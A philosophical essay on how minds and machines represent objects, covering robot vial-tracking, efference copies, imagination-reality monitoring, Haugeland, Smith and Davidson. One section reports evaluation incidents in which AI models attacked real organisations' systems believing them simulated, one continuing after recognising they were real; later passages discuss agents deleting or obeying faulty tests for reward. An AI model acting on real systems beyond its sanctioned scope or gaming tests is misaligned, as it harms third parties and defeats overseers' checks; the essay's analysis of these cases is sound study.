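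The redwood is a good example of an unclear boundary, but it doesn't answer Toribio's objection. It also leaves Strawson's point mostly intact, because the wood and leaves were there when nobody was looking, even if they became one tree or several only when someone had an interest in counting them. Toribio's objection is a serious problem for Smith's hope of explaining subjects and objects without assuming any. It is much less of a problem for his account of what a system has to do when it loses contact with something, because anyone who asks whether a robot can keep track of a vial may assume that robots and vials exist.

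### A robot and two vials

A robot with a memory seems better able than Smith's computer to represent an object it cannot sense, because it can store information about the object and use it later. Whether this is enough depends on what the robot takes the information to be about. Suppose a laboratory robot fills a vial with Ana's blood at nine o'clock and puts it in slot 4 of a rack. At noon, while the robot is charging, a technician moves the vial to the fridge and puts a similar-looking one with Ben's blood in slot 4. At one o'clock the robot adds a chemical to the vial in slot 4. At two o'clock the technician tells the robot what she did.

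The way the robot revises its records at two o'clock is a better test than its mistake at one o'clock. It would be unfair to fail the robot for that mistake, since a person would probably have made it too.

| How the robot uses its records | Where is Ana's blood? | Whose blood has the chemical in it? |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the record for slot 4 unchanged | Slot 4 | Ana's |
| It moves the whole record for slot 4 to the fridge | Fridge | Ana's |
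| It keeps a separate history for each vial | Fridge | Ben's |

Only the last row is right. The robot in the second row has learned where Ana's vial is now, but it attributes to that vial something that happened to the other one. To get both answers right, a robot has to split its record for "slot 4" at noon, assigning the earlier events to one vial and the later events to the other. It then has to treat Ana's vial as having been in the fridge while the robot was working on Ben's.

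A language model would probably get these answers right if someone typed out the story, because the puzzle is easy once the vials have been described as two things. An agent built on such a model could still fail in the laboratory. If it writes "Ana's blood: slot 4" in its notes and has no other memory of that day the next morning, it will take whichever vial is in slot 4. "The vial I filled at nine" is a better note. It is also a description, but it doesn't fit Ben's vial, which the robot never filled. The agent would then need a way to find out which vial the note describes, such as a camera recording, a scratch on the glass or the technician's account.

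Barcodes would help in practice, and they allow a further test. The technician could move the barcode from Ana's vial to Ben's in view of the robot's camera. If the robot takes "Ana's vial" to mean whichever vial has that barcode, it will go to Ben's. If it treats the barcode as evidence of which vial is Ana's, it will discount the barcode after seeing it moved. To pass, the robot must treat position and appearance as evidence too, so that its record remains about the same vial even if any of these changes or turns out to have been misleading.

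The robot would also need something like Evans's simple theory. An empty slot might mean that someone has taken the vial, that the camera is pointing at the wrong rack, or that the light is off. Only the first is a reason to search the fridge. If the robot finds a stranger's vial in slot 4, it should keep Ana's record open instead of overwriting it with the new contents, allow that her vial may be in any of several places, and look for it.

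Engineers could build all of this today with a database that has one row for each vial. The robot might pass every test, but the engineers would have divided the laboratory into vials for it. A more telling case would be a robot that learned to keep such histories from its own camera and gripper, without anyone telling it to track vials. Researchers could then give it unfamiliar kinds of objects, such as lumps of wax that can melt together and split, and see whether it still kept one history for each.

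## Telling the world from one's own activity and imagination

When a robot turns its camera 10 degrees to the right, a rack of vials shifts 10 degrees to the left in the image. The image would change the same way if the camera stayed still and someone slid the rack to the left. People's eyes make rapid movements called *saccades* about three times a second. Each one also shifts the image on the retina, and *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* points out that nothing at the retina distinguishes this shift from a movement of the whole surroundings. Yet a room doesn't seem to jump when someone looks around it.

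### Subtracting one's own movement

In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that animals solve this problem by subtraction. On their account, which *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it, the *efference copy*, to the sensory system. The copy makes it possible to predict how the movement will change the stimulation. Anything left over must come from the world:

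change due to the world = total change − predicted change.

Suppose a woman's eyes turn 10 degrees to the right, and the predicted image shift is 10 degrees to the left. If the image shifts by exactly that much, subtracting the prediction leaves nothing, and the scene looks still. If it shifts by 13 degrees, the extra 3 degrees count as movement in the scene. If she presses gently on the side of one eye, the eye moves without the usual command, so there is no prediction to subtract and the room seems to move.

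Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested their idea on flies. If a gust turns a fly to the right, the scene sweeps left across its eyes, and a reflex turns the fly back to the left. This reflex should also undo the fly's own turns, but it doesn't. To test whether this is because the fly switches the reflex off while it turns, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction of the motion it saw. With the reflex off, the fly should have turned normally. Instead, once it began to move in either direction, it went round and round.

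Subtracting the predicted motion from the seen motion explains the circling. If the fly turns right at 100 degrees per second, the scene is predicted to sweep left at the same speed. With the head upside down, the scene sweeps right at 100 instead, so subtracting the prediction leaves 200 degrees per second of rightward motion. The reflex then makes the fly turn further right to follow the scene, which produces still more motion. The circling alone shows only that the reflex was active, because reversed vision could cause circling without any subtraction. But normal flies turn freely, so if the reflex is also active in them, something must be cancelling the visual motion that their turns cause.

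Researchers have since recorded signals of this kind in fruit flies. In *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016) describe a silencing input that reaches a neuron linked to the reflex when the fly makes a rapid turn in flight. The flies were tethered, so their attempts to turn didn't rotate them, and the input could not have come from the scene sweeping past. They then recorded from nine types of cell that contribute to the reflex and found that the strength of the input differed among them, whereas a simple off-switch would probably have affected them all alike.

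In primates, a pathway through the thalamus may carry a copy of the eye-movement command. *Visual Space Constructed by Saccade Motor Maps* reports that when researchers inactivated this pathway in monkeys, they became inaccurate at judging whether something had moved. The same happened to a patient with damage there.

A robot that tracks vials would need a mechanism like this, or it would record that every vial had moved whenever it looked around. But a system can subtract the effects of its own activity without representing anything as an object. A speakerphone uses a copy of the signal it sends to its loudspeaker to remove the echo from what its microphone picks up. This separates its own sound from the sounds in the room, though nothing in it represents any of those sounds as a voice. The fly's subtraction may be similar, and it falls well short of drawing Evans's distinction between an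 experience and what the experience is of.

### Why people need to monitor their imagination

Imagining something can also produce activity that resembles the effect of an external object. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why the brain would work in a way that risks confusing the two. Suppose a woman imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through her door. To get a useful answer, she has to use what she has learned from seeing how things look as they turn. A complete duplicate of her visual system, used only for imagining, would prevent any confusion but waste a great deal of brain tissue. Copying only the image of the couch would leave out what she has learned about how couches move, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next.

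Brains seem to use the visual system for both seeing and imagining. Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) describes how Wadia's team recorded from more than 700 individual neurons in an area involved in recognising objects. The team worked out how the cells responded to hundreds of images, then had participants close their eyes and imagine one of the objects they had seen. The findings suggest that seeing and imagining an object share a neural code. Something must then determine whether activity in this area comes from seeing an object or imagining it.

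Sorting perceived from imagined content is called *reality monitoring*. Psychologists originally studied it in memory. According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, an influential theory holds that memories don't include a record of their source, so people have to judge it from clues, such as how much sensory detail a memory contains and whether it contains traces of the effort of imagining.

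Similar clues could help someone tell whether she is seeing or imagining something now, but none of them is decisive. Imagery usually contains less detail than sight, but it can include details she doesn't need, such as the colour of a couch when only its size matters. She usually controls what she imagines, but images can also come to her involuntarily, and she has some control over what she sees when she pays attention to part of it. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore think that the brain has to weigh several clues, and that their importance varies with the task.

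### When imagined stripes look real

In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of the people noticed the pictures. This suggests that an intention to imagine works rather like an efference copy, causing the brain to discount any signal that matches it.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this explanation against two others. Online participants looked at flickering noise and imagined stripes that tilted left or right. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes gradually faded in until they were barely visible. The researchers then asked each participant whether there had been stripes on the screen, and asked only once because people who know that real stripes may appear start looking for them.

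If seeing and imagining are separate, people should detect real stripes equally often whether or not they have the same tilt as the imagined ones. If the brain discounts what it intends to imagine, people should miss matching stripes more often. A third explanation is that the brain adds the two signals and treats the total as real if it passes a threshold. Suppose the real stripes contribute 1 unit, the imagery contributes 2, and the threshold is 2.5. Neither signal is strong enough by itself, but together they make 3, so matching stripes should seem real more often.

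The results for 272 participants supported the third explanation. When the tilts matched, 41% said that the stripes were real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, those who said the stripes were real rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2). Most participants wrongly denied that there were real stripes, but many of them may have failed to see the stripes rather than mistaken them for imagined ones.

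In a second experiment, no stripes appeared on the last trial, but about 40 of 339 people (12%) reported that the stripes they had been imagining were on the screen. They too rated their imagery higher than the others did. The researchers had excluded another 23 people who reported stripes with the wrong tilt, so guessing may account for some of the 40 reports.

Perky's result is hard to reconcile with these findings. Her sample was small, and Dijkstra and Fleming think the result may have been a false positive. They also suggest that people in 1910 may have had a higher threshold, because they had little reason to expect a moving or hidden picture on a wall.

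Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked whether people know when this is happening to them. On each trial, participants looked for faint stripes and rated their confidence in their answer. Imagining matching stripes made them more likely to report stripes, but no better at telling when stripes were present. For example, someone's rate of reporting stripes might rise from 80% to 87% on trials with stripes and from 20% to 29% on trials without them. In the standard model of such decisions, this happens if imagery adds the same amount to the signal on every trial.

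The participants' standards for being confident shifted along with their standards for reporting stripes. If they had been able to recognise the effect, they should have been less confident when they reported stripes that they were also imagining. When asked at the end, they showed some awareness that imagining had influenced them, but this awareness was unrelated to how much insight their confidence ratings showed. So a person can understand that her imagination may mislead her without being able to tell when it has.

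### A threshold in the brain

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the combined signal in the brain. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails* reports that 26 people in a scanner looked for faint stripes while imagining stripes with the same tilt or a different one. Real stripes appeared on half the trials. People were more likely to report stripes when the tilts matched and the imagery was vivid, even when no real stripes appeared.

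Participants were more likely to say that the stripes were real, whether or not they were, when activity was stronger in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps process what people see. When they judged the stripes to be real, activity in the anterior insula, which is farther forward, rose with activity in the fusiform gyrus. The researchers think that the fusiform gyrus combines the signals from sight and imagery, and that the insula compares the total with a threshold.

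This evidence is correlational. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that the researchers hope to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether that changes what people take to be real. Stripes are also a very simple case. Dijkstra told the magazine that someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant probably won't think it is real, because they know pink elephants don't exist. So the threshold may depend on what a person already believes about the world.

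If the theory is right, people use the strength of a signal to tell imagination from perception, whereas a fly uses an efference copy to identify changes caused by its own turns. Strength is only a clue to where a signal came from, but it is usually a good one because imagery lacks the input that the eyes provide. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that animals need to cancel the effects of their movements because those effects can be as strong as the effects of outside events. Imagery is normally too weak to need cancelling, but people who rely on strength can make mistakes when imagery is unusually vivid or a real thing is very faint.

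### Does monitoring make perception conscious?

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau gives such a monitor a much larger role. On his *perceptual reality monitoring* theory, a person consciously sees something when a mechanism towards the front of her brain classifies activity in her visual system as a reliable sign of the world rather than noise. The 2025 findings fit Lau's proposal. A commentary, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), describes them as evidence that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus.

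In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on several scientific theories, including this one, to list 14 properties that would count as evidence of consciousness in an AI system. One is a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.

The stripes experiments don't directly support the claim about consciousness. People who correctly judged that they had only imagined the stripes could still say how vivid the stripes were, so a signal apparently doesn't have to be judged real before someone can experience it. A defender of the theory can reply that the monitor sorts signals into perception, imagination and noise, and that only noise is not conscious. Dijkstra and colleagues think the same circuits may distinguish all three, but nobody has yet established this.

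A system can be very good at telling perception from imagination without representing an external world. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) compares this kind of reality monitoring to a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network generates images and the other, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real photographs. A discriminator could sort images by source extremely well, giving every photograph of a lizard a score near 1 and every generated image a score near 0, but you couldn't tell from its score where the lizard was, or even that there was one.

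Lau could answer that his monitor works on representations that the visual system has already formed. If one of these represents a lizard on a leaf, the monitor's output signals to the rest of the brain that it can act as if the lizard were there. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the visual representations pick out the lizard and the monitor only marks them as trustworthy.

How real an experience seems doesn't always determine whether a person believes it is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost some of their sight and see things that aren't there, generally know that those things are unreal. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming while the dream still feels real. In both cases, the experience wrongly seems real, and the person corrects the error using what she knows about her situation.

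### Taking one's own output as evidence

A machine without imagery can still confuse its own activity with evidence about the world. A *sequence model* learns to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a text or the next move of an expert. Developers can then use its predictions to choose what it does. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explained how choosing actions this way can lead to that confusion.

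In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The same problem arises if the expert is less reliable, so suppose that she opens the right box 90% of the time. When the prize is equally likely to be in either box, seeing her open box 1 is good evidence:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

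Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, its confidence that the prize is there rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the choice provides no evidence of that. Over 1,000 such games, it would predict about 900 prizes and find about 500.

To avoid this, the model has to treat its choice as an *intervention*, an action whose cause lies outside the process that it learned about. Let q be the probability that the model opens box 1. Since the model doesn't know where the prize is, q is the same in both cases, and it cancels out:

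P(prize in 1 | do(open box 1)) = (q × 0.5) / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5.

The expression "do" marks the action as the model's own, but what happens afterwards is still evidence. Suppose the model hears a croak as it lifts the lid, and a croak is four times as likely if the box contains the frog. The model that treated its choice as an intervention should now be 20% confident that the prize is in the box, while the one that took its choice as evidence would still be 69% confident.

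Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot making the same mistake. It guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. Repetition makes the problem worse. In the example with the boxes, choosing box 1 twice without looking inside would raise the model's confidence to almost 99%.

Interventions have been compared with efference copies because both prevent a system from mistaking its own actions for something the environment did. The comparison is helpful, but an efference copy removes the effects of an action from the evidence about the world, whereas an intervention stops the system from inferring the action's usual causes, such as an expert's knowledge of where a prize is.

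The model can't make this mistake if it sees where the prize is before it chooses. Training can also correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues showed how to teach a model to treat some data as observations and other data as interventions. In 2024, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reported that retraining a model on its own actions also works. In the example, the retraining data would show the model opening box 1 equally often wherever the prize was, so the model would learn that its choice isn't evidence of where the prize is.

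To tell the world from its own activity, a system needs more than labels on its outputs. A chatbot's input may mark which sentences the chatbot wrote, but these marks help only if the chatbot has learned to give those sentences less weight as evidence about the world.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

A system can correctly represent its input as coming from outside and still be wrong about what is out there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's AI models mistook real organisations' computer systems for parts of a simulated exercise. The company found these cases in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

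In these cases the models treated real things as imitations, which is the opposite of the error made by the man in the desert, who took a plastic scorpion for a live one. The strength of the signal could not have helped them, because a good simulation sends a model the same kind of data as a real system. Anthropic notes that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one.

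A model called Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that its planned action would be wrong if so. It concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. It never reconsidered, and when outside systems later responded to its actions, it took them for scripted actors.

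Unfamiliar institutions and a later year are poor reasons for a model to conclude that its surroundings are simulated. Its training data stop at some date, so a model used after that date should expect to meet both in the real world as well. Suppose its instructions make it 95% confident that its surroundings are simulated. If it sees a date that is equally likely in a real system and a simulated one, it should remain 95% confident. If it discovers something that is 20 times as likely in a real system, its confidence should fall to about 49%.

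An internal research model made a discovery of the second kind. It too had treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but then it noticed that one of them belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the system was real and stopped. To do this, it had to apply the new evidence to something it had already classified, much as the man did when he turned the scorpion over.

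The third model, Opus 4.7, found a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and assumed this was its target. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company's system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models are better at telling real systems from simulated ones. But the Opus 4.7 runs do show that a model can recognise that something is real without treating that as a reason to stop, which bears on whether a system must also care about the difference.

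## Answering to the object: norms, commitment and judgment

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 acknowledged that a company's computer system was real, and it carried on anyway. Either it never fully took the system to be real, or it did and this made no difference to its actions. John Haugeland's account of objectivity helps to distinguish these possibilities. He thought that to take something as an object is to treat it as the standard for whether one is right. Someone who does this has to work out which of two conflicting findings is wrong.

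### What a chess player has to notice

Haugeland explained his view with chess. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a paper critical of his view, he distinguished two kinds of skill. A player's *mundane skills* let her recognise the pieces, see where they are and move them. Her *constitutive skills* let her tell whether what she recognises meets the standards that make the game chess.

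Suppose White has one bishop left. A player sees it on a light square, and two moves later she sees it on a dark one. Her mundane skills give her no reason to doubt either observation, since with them she could recognise a bishop on any of the 64 squares. But a bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour, and her constitutive skills let her recognise that something has gone wrong. Perhaps she misread a square, mistook a pawn for the bishop, or didn't notice her opponent accidentally nudge the piece. She can check the record of the moves or ask him. If nothing restores a legal position, she has to stop treating what is on the board as a game of chess. She can't play on as if bishops sometimes moved between light and dark squares.

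Haugeland calls what the standards rule out the *excluded zone*. For this bishop, it contains 32 squares. The player must be able to recognise a bishop on one of them, because otherwise she would never discover that anything was wrong. She must also not abandon the standard at the first sign of trouble. Haugeland wrote that "all 'testing' is a farce" if players drop the standard whenever it is inconvenient, because no observation could then count against another.

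### Deer, cows and cups

The two kinds of skill also offer an answer to the disjunction problem. A woman sees what she takes to be a deer at the far end of a field, but when she walks closer, it looks like a cow. The two observations conflict only because she holds that deer don't turn into cows. Otherwise, the animal could have been a deer a minute ago and a cow now. She looks again from the side and hears the animal moo, and these findings, in Haugeland's phrase, "gang up on" the first one. She concludes that it was a cow all along. Her word "deer" therefore doesn't mean "deer or distant cow", because she treats calling the distant cow a deer as a mistake.

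A frog that snaps at a fly and then at a pellet also makes two responses, but as far as anyone knows, it has no standard by which the two would conflict. Haugeland thought that theories of content face the disjunction problem because they consider only responses of this kind.

He also rejected the idea that the community supplies the missing standard, which would make a person wrong if she says "deer" where others would not. A community can set the standard for greetings, because whatever everyone in a village counts as a proper greeting is one. But if every villager took distant cows for deer, they would all be wrong, and any of them could find this out by walking across the field.

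For ordinary things, the standards concern how something can behave over time and from different points of view. Haugeland wrote that people would normally dismiss as unreal any "thing" that popped in and out of existence, changed its properties capriciously or differed with whoever was looking at it. Suppose a man puts a cup on a table, turns away to fetch milk, and turns back to find it gone. A creature that only placed features could register "cup here" and then "no cup here" and do nothing more. The man assumes that someone has taken the cup, or that he put it on the other table, and he looks for it. If infants do expect a rotating screen to stop against a hidden box, their expectation resembles a standard of this kind. To hold such a standard in Haugeland's sense, an infant would also have to treat a violation as a reason to check.

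### When the standard is wrong

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that on Haugeland's theory the standards themselves can never be wrong. Findings can conflict with one another but not with a standard, and anyone who changes a standard changes the game. This is true of chess, but it is much less plausible for cats. Suppose scientists discovered that all cats have always been robots. People's standards require cats to be animals, so on Haugeland's view there would never have been any cats. It seems more natural to say that there are cats and that everyone was wrong about what they are. Haugeland also treated rationality as part of what makes a state a belief. But people often have inconsistent beliefs, which would be impossible if this standard worked like the rules of chess.

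Haugeland said that scientists repair their standards as well as their observations, but he described this as changing the game. An example suggests that this description is wrong. A girl who thinks that crawling animals never turn into flying ones keeps a caterpillar in a jar, and one morning finds a butterfly there. She suspects her brother of swapping them, so she gets another caterpillar and tapes down the lid. Later she finds another butterfly. She should then give up the standard, and it would be odd to say that she had changed the subject, because she has learned something about caterpillars.

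But she could learn it only because she held the standard firmly enough to suspect her brother first. Haugeland's account can answer the objection if it allows people to revise their standards, as well as their observations, in response to objects. That version also fits better with his own idea that the object determines whether a judgment is correct.

### Smith's three demands

Smith developed Haugeland's view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). As drossbucket explains Smith's term "deferring", a system defers if it knows that the world takes precedence over its representation when the two don't match.

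Suppose a shop's records list 12 boxes on a shelf, but a clerk counts 11 and changes the record. A program connected to a scanner could do the same, but it might only be following a rule to always keep the newest number. If the scanner missed a box hidden behind another, the program would replace a correct record with a wrong one and wouldn't check it. The clerk wants the record to match what is on the shelf, and she treats her latest count only as evidence of that. If 11 seems wrong to her, she moves the front row and counts again.

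Smith's second demand was that the difference between right and wrong must matter to the system itself. Elliott Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Smith borrowed Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". Hauser illustrates the problem with the kind of early medical program that might suggest boiling an infected kidney to treat it. This would cure the infection but kill the patient, and the program had no connection to the world in which both things happen.

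The system must also take itself to be a knower, as the clerk's case suggests. A change in her count from 12 to 11 could mean that a box has gone or that one of the counts was wrong. To consider that her own count was wrong, she has to think of herself as someone who counts and can miscount. Without that idea, she could only conclude that the shelf had changed.

Smith used *judgment* for thinking that meets all these demands, and *reckoning* for what computers do, which is manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. But Mitchell also quotes him as saying that judgment is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and he compared it to wisdom and even virtue. This makes the word too broad, because someone can take objects as objects without acting ethically. A thief who plans to steal three boxes may count the boxes on the shelf with great care, doubt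 his count and check it. He takes them as objects as fully as the clerk does, though he is dishonest. Hauser wishes that Smith had discussed people who lack judgment, and gives racism and sexism as examples, but racists can presumably still recognize ordinary objects such as chairs.

Hauser also points out that AI systems increasingly create parts of social reality, such as credit scores, so that deferring to the world comes to mean deferring to algorithms. A credit score resembles a greeting, in that the system can hardly be wrong about what score it has issued. But the system can be wrong about whether the customer will repay a loan, and there it would have to defer to what she does, whatever score it gave her.

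### Davidson's second creature

The woman in the field corrected herself without help. Davidson argued in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that nobody could do this without having communicated with other people.

Davidson's argument begins with surprise. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties it and finds no coin. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but to be surprised she has to recognise that what she believed was false, so she needs the idea of a belief and of a fact that doesn't depend on it. Davidson held that any creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. He thought that telling colours apart, learning to find more food and generalising to new cases are not enough for having beliefs, because a creature could do all of these without contrasting what it believes with what is so.

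Davidson then asked where the contrast comes from. A child learns to say "table" in front of tables because a teacher rewards her. A chain of causes runs from the table through the light to her retina, and any link in it might count as what she is responding to. Davidson thought nothing about the child alone settles which link it is. But the teacher responds both to the table and to the child's word, and the causal chains leading to each of them meet at the table. Davidson called this *triangulation*. It also allows for error, because the child's response and the teacher's can fail to match, as when the child has come to expect a table whenever the teacher says "table" and one day there isn't one.

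The claim about the child alone seems too strong, because constancy already ties some of a frog's responses to distant things without another frog observing it. Triangulation also leaves several candidates for the object, since the table, its top and the nearest piece of furniture could each be where the two causal chains meet.

To complete the argument, Davidson had to show that only communication can provide the idea of objective truth, and he admitted that he didn't know how. He offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. Two observers can work out the distance together. If one sees a tree due north, and another standing 100 metres to the east sees it to the north-west, the tree is 100 metres from the first observer.

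But a person who isn't bolted down can walk the 100 metres and take both sightings herself. Likewise, a solitary thinker could compare what she finds at different times, as the woman did with the cow. Davidson could reply that she needs the idea of a lasting thing before she can treat her findings as conflicting. Even if she does, it doesn't follow that she could only have got that idea from other people.

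A story by Donald Weiss, which Davidson discusses, illustrates the difficulty. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth, alone and without a language. One day he heats an unfamiliar metal and can't hammer it out. He tries again more slowly, paces about, sits still for 15 minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks that Arthur must have reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that this follows if Arthur was surprised, but Davidson's theory implies that a creature that has never communicated with anyone can't be surprised. If a creature like Arthur existed, it would be more reasonable to give up the theory than to deny that he had found out he was wrong.

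### Infants, dogs and monkeys

On a strict reading, Haugeland, Smith and Davidson all exclude infants and most or all animals. Davidson does so explicitly. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves up a maple, but the dog barks up the oak, and Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and he can't see what would settle the question. He adds that believing that something is a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

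Haugeland could be just as severe. A person who carves graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, because that isn't what screwdrivers are for, but "an ape could not misuse a stick, no matter what it did", he wrote. The web page *remissão referencial* reproduces the passage from Haugeland (2013).

Burge would be right that these demands over-intellectualise perception if they were meant to define it, since a frog can apparently get a fly's size wrong without having any standards. They are more convincing as an account of what it takes to discover one's own mistakes.

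Temple's dissertation, *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* (2017), makes room for both. It keeps Haugeland's account of objectivity but denies that having concepts requires language. It describes three abilities that build on one another: representing things, recombining representations freely as concepts, and thinking about one's own thinking. An animal that solves problems by recombining what it knows could have concepts without being able to think about its own thoughts. Experiments could then test how many of these abilities a species has. If Malcolm's dog stopped barking, sniffed its way back along the trail and went to the maple, it would have done at least a little of what the woman did in the field.

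Monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators are a disputed case. Adams and Maher discuss vervets, whose adults may punish their young for false alarms and reward them for correct ones, though the evidence is uncertain. They think such correction might make the monkeys' visual experiences genuine representations. Davidson describes monkeys with three such calls as an example of triangulation, but denies that they have beliefs, because they have no language.

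Correction by others has the weakness that Haugeland found in communal standards. A young vervet that is cuffed for giving the eagle call at a pigeon may learn to reserve the call for eagles, or it may learn to call only when the adults would. These lessons lead to different behavior when the adults are wrong. Suppose the whole troop gives the eagle call at a harmless stork. A monkey that had watched the stork at close range and stopped calling at it, whatever the others did, would be using the stork rather than the troop as the standard for its calls.

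### Correcting oneself

Adams and Maher require less of a system than Haugeland or Smith do. They call a system *originally beholden* to a norm if it can modify its own behaviour when it fails to meet the norm, and *derivatively beholden* if something else has to modify it. If Nat says that a window should be shut, the window is derivatively beholden to that norm, because somebody has to shut it. If he tells himself to shut his mouth, he is originally beholden, because he can do it himself.

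In their view, original intentionality requires a system to be originally beholden to a norm of accuracy. Constancy mechanisms are not originally beholden to one, because they can do nothing about their own predictable errors. A system must be able to respond to errors, though it doesn't have to correct or even recognise every one.

The norm has to be one of accuracy, because otherwise a thermostat would count as representing external objects. A thermostat responds when a room is too cold, but it can't correct its setting if somebody bends its bimetallic strip. Machines that learn are harder to classify.

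An image classifier seems to be in the same position as the window, because a separate training program adjusts its connections and nothing adjusts them after training. If we count the training program as part of the system, the system does correct itself, but only to match the annotators' labels. Where to draw the boundary is also a question for a young vervet, because adults supply the corrections but its own brain does the learning.

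A predictor can correct its errors without an annotator. Suppose a program estimates the position of a vial from camera images, and moves its estimate halfway towards the position shown in each new image. If the estimate is 10 cm and the images show 14, it goes to 12, then 13, then 13.5. The program modifies its own behaviour in response to its errors, so it seems to meet Adams and Maher's criterion. But a speakerphone that readjusts itself whenever it detects a remaining echo would meet it too, so the criterion can't be sufficient unless speakerphones have original intentionality. Adams and Maher present it mainly as a requirement, and they leave open what more a sensory system needs to meet it.

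The predictor can't distinguish an error about the vial from an error about the next image. If someone bumps the camera and the whole image shifts by 4 cm, the program will move its estimate, reduce its errors to almost nothing and be wrong about the vial. A program with standards like Haugeland's could detect that every vial in the rack had shifted at once. Since vials don't do that by themselves, it would infer that the camera had moved. A large network might learn to do this, but its low prediction error wouldn't show that it had.

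Agents built on language models can run a program, read the result and revise what they said about it. Suppose an agent writes a calendar program and reports that it handles leap years correctly. The agent then runs a test and finds that the program accepts 29 February 2100, a date that will not exist. It withdraws its claim, works out that the program treats every fourth year as a leap year, adds the exception for most century years and runs the test again. Unlike the predictor, the agent treats its earlier statement and a new finding as incompatible and looks for the cause, without anyone telling it that the statement was false.

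A faulty test would show what the agent defers to. Suppose a test treats 29 February 2000 as an invalid date. The date is valid, because century years divisible by 400 are leap years. An agent that defers to the test will break the program to make it pass, while one that defers to the calendar will leave the program alone and report that the test is wrong. The clerk and the scanner program differ in the same way. It would also be worth checking what else the agent revises. If it had told the user that the program was ready for release because it handled leap years, it should withdraw that statement too.

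An agent that did all this reliably would meet Adams and Maher's criterion and much of Haugeland's account. A laboratory agent that doubted its record of what was in a vial and tested the contents would be a better example than the calendar. People instituted the calendar, as they did greetings, and it is hard for everyone to be wrong about it. The agent could also repeat its mistake next week if neither its network nor its notes had changed. This seems a less important objection, since a man with severe amnesia can still find out that he was wrong about a cup.

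### Does anything matter to it?

Smith would still ask whether the agent cares about being right, but it is hard to say what this adds. drossbucket can't tell which parts of Smith's account sketch a specific mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. In a comment there, David Chapman, who had not read the book, guesses its main point is that original intentionality depends on caring about the world, but nobody clearly understands what such caring would be.

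Commitment might mean having something at stake. Mitchell says that chatbots have no "self" for which anything is at stake. But a stake probably isn't enough, since a bacterium has something at stake because it can die, and it presumably doesn't take anything as an object. It is also unclear whether a stake is necessary. A bored clerk on her last day has nothing to lose by a miscount, but she may still count again because a total of 11 looks wrong.

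Her second count suggests a more useful reading, in which caring means being ready to keep checking even when this takes effort or the answer is unwelcome. This is close to Haugeland's commitment, and researchers could test for it. They could reward an agent for reporting that a program passes all its tests, while letting it earn the reward by deleting the failing test. An agent that deletes the test is responding to the reward, whereas one that repairs the program, or admits that it can't, is at least behaving as though the state of the program mattered. Researchers could then raise the reward to measure how much it mattered.

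A defender of Smith may object that such behaviour shows only what the developers care about, since they trained the agent to behave that way. But a child may at first check her sums only because her teacher insists, and the right answer can still come to matter to her. The defender might instead say that real caring is a feeling. Smith would then need a further argument that only a conscious system can take an object as an object.

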